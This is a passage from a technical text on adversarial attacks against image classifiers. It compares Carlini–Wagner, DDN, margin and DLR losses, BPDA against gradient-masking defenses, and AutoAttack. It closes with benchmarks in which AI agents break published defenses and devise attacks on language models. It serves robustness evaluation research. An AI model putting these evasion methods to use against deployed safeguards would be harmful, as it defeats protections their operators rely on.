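The L2 attack broke nearly every defense described so far, often after small changes to its loss. But it is slow, it doesn't always find the closest adversarial example, and some defenses can stop it without making a network more robust. Most later attacks dropped the search for c and the tanh substitution, but many kept some version of the logit margin.

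### The cost of searching for c

Each value of c requires a fresh run of the optimizer, so trying nine values takes up to nine times as long as trying one. A good first guess can't replace the search, because the best c varies so much between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Attacking adversarially trained networks often required larger values than attacking ordinary ones.

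Their own attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), has no c. It holds the changed image at a set distance ε from the original and adjusts ε as it goes. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and rescale it to a chosen length, so that its original size doesn't matter.
2. Add the result to the perturbation.
3. Reduce ε by 5% if the image was adversarial at the start of the step, and raise it by 5% if it wasn't.
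4. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to length ε, then clip the pixels to the valid range.

In the linear example used earlier, the boundary lies at distance 2. DDN starts with ε = 1 and raises it until the image becomes adversarial at step 15, when ε is 2.079. It then alternates between lowering and raising ε, and each pair of changes lowers ε by 0.25%, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. By step 45 the attack has an adversarial image at distance 2.002. Carlini's code finds the exact answer in this example, but only after running up to 40,000 steps with values of c that are too small.

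Rony and colleagues compared untargeted versions of both attacks, including a Carlini–Wagner attack cut down to four rounds of 25 steps:

| Dataset | Attack | Gradient computations | Mean L2 | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, full | 54,007 | 1.40 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, short | 100 | 1.74 | 2 seconds |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.46 | 2 seconds |
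| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, full | 36,009 | 0.154 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, short | 60 | 0.192 | 3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.150 | 5 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, full | 21,309 | 0.47 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, short | 63 | 1.58 | 6 minutes |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 0.38 | 10 minutes |

Every attack in the table always succeeded, except that DDN failed on 0.4% of ImageNet images. The short Carlini–Wagner attack did much worse than DDN, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned its learning rate and starting value of c for each dataset. When they gave it the hardest target label for each MNIST digit, it succeeded only 70% of the time, while DDN always succeeded.

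DDN's lead on ImageNet depends partly on how the Carlini–Wagner attack was run. Carlini and Wagner originally reported a mean distance of 0.32 for the best of 100 targeted attacks on each image, which is smaller than the 0.36 that DDN's untargeted attack reached with 1,000 steps. The two results used the same network design but different images. DDN did better when both attacks had to produce a chosen label, with a mean of 0.84 against 0.96 in the average case and 1.22 against 2.22 for the hardest labels, though the Carlini–Wagner figures again come from the original paper's images.

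The Carlini–Wagner attack was less reliable on the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. Its mean distance there was 2.08, compared with 1.84 for DDN. Keeping the closest result for each image from Carlini–Wagner, DDN and DeepFool lowered the mean to 1.69. With changes limited to an L2 distance of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 73.0% under Carlini–Wagner alone and 67.3% under the three attacks together, so testing with Carlini–Wagner alone would have overestimated the network's robustness by about six percentage points.

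### Comparison with exact minima

Comparing attacks shows which one finds the smallest distortion, but not how close that distortion is to the true minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured that gap on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a program to prove what the minimum is.

The program, Reluplex, takes a distance δ and either proves that no adversarial example exists within δ of the image or produces one. Carlini and colleagues started from the Carlini–Wagner attack's result and repeatedly halved the range in which the minimum could lie, until they knew it to within 0.001. They used ten images with nine wrong labels each, and measured L∞ and L1 distance rather than L2. Many of the 90 searches ran out of time, so the averages cover only those that finished:

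| Network and distance | Searches finished | Carlini–Wagner | Exact minimum | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Some individual results were much worse than these averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47%, depending on the target class.

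In the most extreme cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the closest adversarial example for most targets. A small step toward the known solution put gradient descent on the right path, but random steps didn't help much. An attacker doesn't know the solution in advance, so the random restarts that Carlini and Wagner recommended may not help much in these cases.

Such errors matter less when a tester compares two networks, provided the attack overshoots by a similar proportion on both. On the 35 attempts that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack, 0.042 and 0.18, give a factor of 4.3.

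The gap could be larger on full-sized networks, where gradient descent can fail in more ways. Even on the small ordinary network, the searches that finished were mostly the easier ones. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 on the finished searches and 0.063 on all 90.

### Standing among newer L2 attacks

For larger networks, the best available substitute for an exact minimum is the closest result that any of many attacks can find. The optimality scores of Cinà and colleagues use that standard. The Carlini–Wagner attack didn't make their top five for L2 on CIFAR-10. DDN shared first place with APGD, at 92.9%. The best Carlini–Wagner implementation, from a library called AdvLib, averages about 82% over the same five networks:

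| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | DDN (Foolbox) | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Adversarially trained with data augmentation | 94.4% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | 81.3% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Gradient masking | 79.0% | 83.2% | 95.8% |
| Certified defense | 58.2% | 88.7% | 88.7% |

The attack remains close to the best on the first two networks but falls well behind on the others. Part of the gap is due to the implementation. CleverHans's version scored 95.2% on the network trained to resist unseen attacks but only 44% on the certified network. The limit of 2,000 passes through the network also weakens the attack, as it did in the L∞ tests.

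Cinà and colleagues noticed that nearly all the leading attacks normalize or project the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the step length. The leading attacks also shorten their steps over the course of a run. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses Adam, which largely keeps the gradient's size from affecting the step length, but the learning rate stays fixed.

### The margin loss in fixed-budget attacks

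The logit margin has had a longer life than the rest of the attack. Most current tests use fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, which maximize a loss within a set distance ε of the original image. With y as the correct class, the untargeted logit margin is

CW(x′) = max over i≠y of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ᵧ

The loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. The attack now has a fixed limit on distance, so it needs no trade-off constant. It usually also drops κ and the tanh substitution.

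Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested the margin loss in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the 2020 paper that introduced a set of attacks called AutoAttack. They ran PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With its best general setting, PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% when it maximized cross-entropy and to 50.4% when it maximized the margin. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the margin was the better loss.

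### A loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein still saw a weakness in the margin. It grows and shrinks with the logits, so a defense could in principle multiply them by an extreme constant to mask its gradients. They replaced the margin with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x′) = −(Z(x′)ᵧ − max over i≠y of Z(x′)ᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here Z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and Z₍₃₎ the third highest. Any constant that multiplies the logits cancels, and so does any constant added to them. The table gives both losses for a few sets of logits, with the correct class first:

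| Logits | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | −6 | −0.86 |
| 800, 200, 100 | −600 | −0.86 |
| 8, 6, 5 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 8, 6, 0 | −2 | −0.25 |

The last two rows show a second difference. Both images have a margin of −2, but the ratio is higher for the one with a single strong rival class. An attack that maximizes the ratio therefore tends to concentrate on one wrong class.

For a targeted attack, the numerator uses the target's logit in place of the highest logit among the wrong classes, and the denominator becomes Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2. With the original denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

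Scale probably isn't the main reason the ratio works better in practice. Under L∞, PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so a constant factor of 100 doesn't change any step unless some numbers become too small or too large to store. The average results were also close, with APGD leaving 49.5% accuracy using the margin and 48.5% using the ratio, and ordinary PGD leaving almost equal accuracy with either.

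The argument for the ratio loss rests on exceptional networks where the margin loss did much worse. On individual networks, the margin loss's result was up to 21 percentage points worse than the ratio loss's, and never more than 5 points better. For L2 attacks, Croce and Hein found only slight differences between the losses.

### Imbalanced gradients

The margin has another weakness that rescaling can't fix. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises a wrong class's logit and one that lowers the correct class's. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the larger one decides where the attack goes, and it may be the wrong way. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, illustrate this with a classifier that has a single input. The numbers here are a made-up version of their example, in which the attacker starts at 0 and may move by at most 2:

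| Input | Correct class's logit | Wrong class's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| −1 | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

Moving right from 0 lowers the correct class's logit by 2 and the wrong class's by only 1, so the margin improves and the attack goes right, where it gets stuck at a margin of −2. The adversarial example is on the left, where the correct class's logit rises at first. An attack that maximized only the wrong class's logit would go left and find it.

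Ma and colleagues built an attack around this observation, called Margin Decomposition. For the first 20 of its 100 steps it follows only one part of the margin, and it switches to the other part at the next restart. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin. They ran it on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with changes of up to 8/255. On six of them, it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points below the best result of four other untargeted attacks. The table shows the accuracy left on four of the six and on a network with standard adversarial training:

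| Training method | CW loss | APGD with DLR | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 52.9% | 45.1% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.6% | 51.8% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral | 61.5% | 46.4% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Sensible | 60.7% | 50.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Standard | 51.5% | 51.2% | 44.7% | 44.5% |

By the CW column, adversarial interpolation is far better than standard training. By the AutoAttack column, it is worse.

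Imbalance doesn't fully explain the CW loss's poor results. On the standard network, where Ma and colleagues found little imbalance, accuracy was 51.5% under the CW attack and 45.3% under PGD with cross-entropy. They gave PGD five restarts but don't mention any for the CW attack, which may explain the difference. Cross-entropy also did as badly as the CW loss on the first four networks. Its gradient includes the same term for lowering the correct class's logit, and that term dominates on these networks.

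Ma and colleagues traced part of the problem to label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability over the wrong classes. This flattens the slopes of the wrong classes' logits, so the slope of the correct class's logit dominates. Adding label smoothing to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%. Under Margin Decomposition, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 44.5%, so label smoothing had not made the network more robust.

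Attacking each wrong class in turn avoids much of this problem but takes more computation. AutoAttack does this, which explains why it beats a single Margin Decomposition attack in the table. When Ma and colleagues put their own attacks into a similar set of four, the results were within half a percentage point of AutoAttack's on every network.

### Defenses that remove the gradient

All these losses depend on a useful gradient reaching the pixels. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defenses that prevent this, a form of gradient masking they called obfuscated gradients. Carlini and colleagues report that the study showed seven defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to be vulnerable. According to Rony and colleagues, only Madry's adversarial training held up in the study.

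Some of these defenses put a step with no useful gradient in front of the classifier. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. One pixel starts at 0.5, and the target class's logit trails the highest logit by 1.5 − 10(q − 0.5), where q is the rounded pixel. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't alter q, so the gradient of this margin is zero. The gradient of the squared distance is also zero at the original image. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack therefore never changes the image, whatever the value of c, and reports failure.

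Athalye and his colleagues got around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real defense to compute the output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes a pixel, so the stand-in can simply be the pixel itself, with a slope of 1. If the attack then moves the pixel up by 0.04 per step, it succeeds on the fourth step:

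| Step | Pixel | Rounded pixel | Target trails by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The adversarial example existed all along, and rounding only hid the way to it.

Other defenses make random choices each time they classify an image, so a step that helps the attack against one set of choices may hurt it against the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs, much as Carlini and Wagner added up the losses of many dropout networks. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when testing randomized defenses. One such defense, a version of a classifier called JEM, had a reported accuracy of 47.6% under attack on CIFAR-10, which AutoAttack reduced to 9.9%.

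### Two masked networks under four attacks

An attacker may not know in advance how a defense interferes with the gradient. AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks that tend to fail in different situations:

- APGD with cross-entropy. APGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, then resumes from the best image so far.
- APGD with the targeted ratio loss, run against nine wrong classes.
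- FAB, the attack that treats the class boundary as flat and steps toward it, also run against nine classes.
- Square Attack, the random search, which needs no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the remaining accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ changes of up to 0.031. Atzmon and colleagues designed one of the defenses, and Xiao and colleagues the other:

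| Attack | Atzmon's network | Xiao's network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| APGD, targeted ratio | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| All four | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Designers' own figure | 43.2% | 52.4% |

Atzmon's network is the one mentioned earlier whose cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Changing the loss is enough to fix the attack, and the figure its designers reported was nearly right.

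Xiao's defense causes a different problem by keeping only the k largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the logits jump and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. FAB didn't fool the network on any additional images. Square Attack did best because it uses random search instead of the gradient. When a random search beats white-box attacks, the gradients are probably misleading, since an attacker with full knowledge of the network should do at least as well as one without it.

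### Why surviving a library's attack proves little

By 2020, adaptive attacks had defeated so many defenses that researchers hardly considered breaking another one to be research. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses that year. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

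Even an attack that wasn't adapted to each defense showed that many of the original evaluations had overstated robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks, using the same settings for all of them. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported for 48 of the networks, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, run from a library with default settings, is a weaker test of a defense than AutoAttack. The attack uses one loss and one kind of optimizer, and the defaults may allow too few steps or never search for the constant c. If the defense masks its gradients or includes a detector, the attack may also be optimizing the wrong objective.

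*AttackBench* reports a 36.9% success rate for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's Carlini–Wagner attack on a gradient-masked network that uses the same kind of defense as Xiao's. That figure is misleading because it includes images the network mislabeled before any attack. These must make up about 34.5% of the images, since a broken attack in the same tests scored 34.5% even though it stopped after querying the network once per image and never computed a gradient.

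The Toolbox's attack changed the label of only about one in 27 of the correctly classified images. Someone relying on it would have concluded that the network's accuracy fell from about 65% to 63%. Foolbox's version of the attack fooled the network on almost every image.

Researchers now test image classifiers with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as the minimal test for any new defense. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by it. AutoAttack works well for adversarially trained networks, which usually have no hidden obstacles to an attack. More unusual defenses also need an adaptive attack. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the most effective method against most image defenses is for a person to write attack code and run it. The quality of the test therefore depends on that person's skill and effort, and a defense's designers have little incentive to try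 hard to break it.

### AI agents as attackers

AI agents could take over some of this work. To measure how well agents do it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues turned published defenses into a benchmark. They searched 612,495 papers, picked out 211 varied defenses with public code, and got the code from 46 of the papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They also included 24 defenses from a self-study course that Carlini and a colleague had rewritten to make the defenses easy to analyze.

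For each defense, an agent gets the source code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within the usual L∞ limit. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on the unaltered images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through four stages, much as a human expert would. The table shows how many of the 51 published implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best model on these, got through each stage:

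| Stage | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Make the network differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a many-step attack | 11 |

Most failures happened before the attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. Gradient masking caused most of the later failures. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no gradient, as Athalye's method requires, but the substitute gradient was just the sum of the image's pixels and gave the attack no useful direction. Giving the agent the paper that described the defense didn't help.

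The published version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, up from 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models were almost equal on the course exercises, at 79% and 75%. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the exercises. The older model evidently understood the attacks well enough to carry them out on clean code, so much of the improvement probably came from handling messy research software better.

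These results come from models released by mid-2025. AI agents have since become much better at programming, so 37% is best read as a lower limit on what they can do now. The first tests already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

However, a perfect score may be impossible. The most robust network that Ma and colleagues tested is 91.2% accurate on unaltered images and 62.5% accurate under AutoAttack, well above half. If the benchmark contains networks like that one, no agent can break them under its rules. Breaking an implementation also doesn't necessarily discredit the original defense, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

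Agents can invent attacks as well as apply known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models. The paper recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defense.
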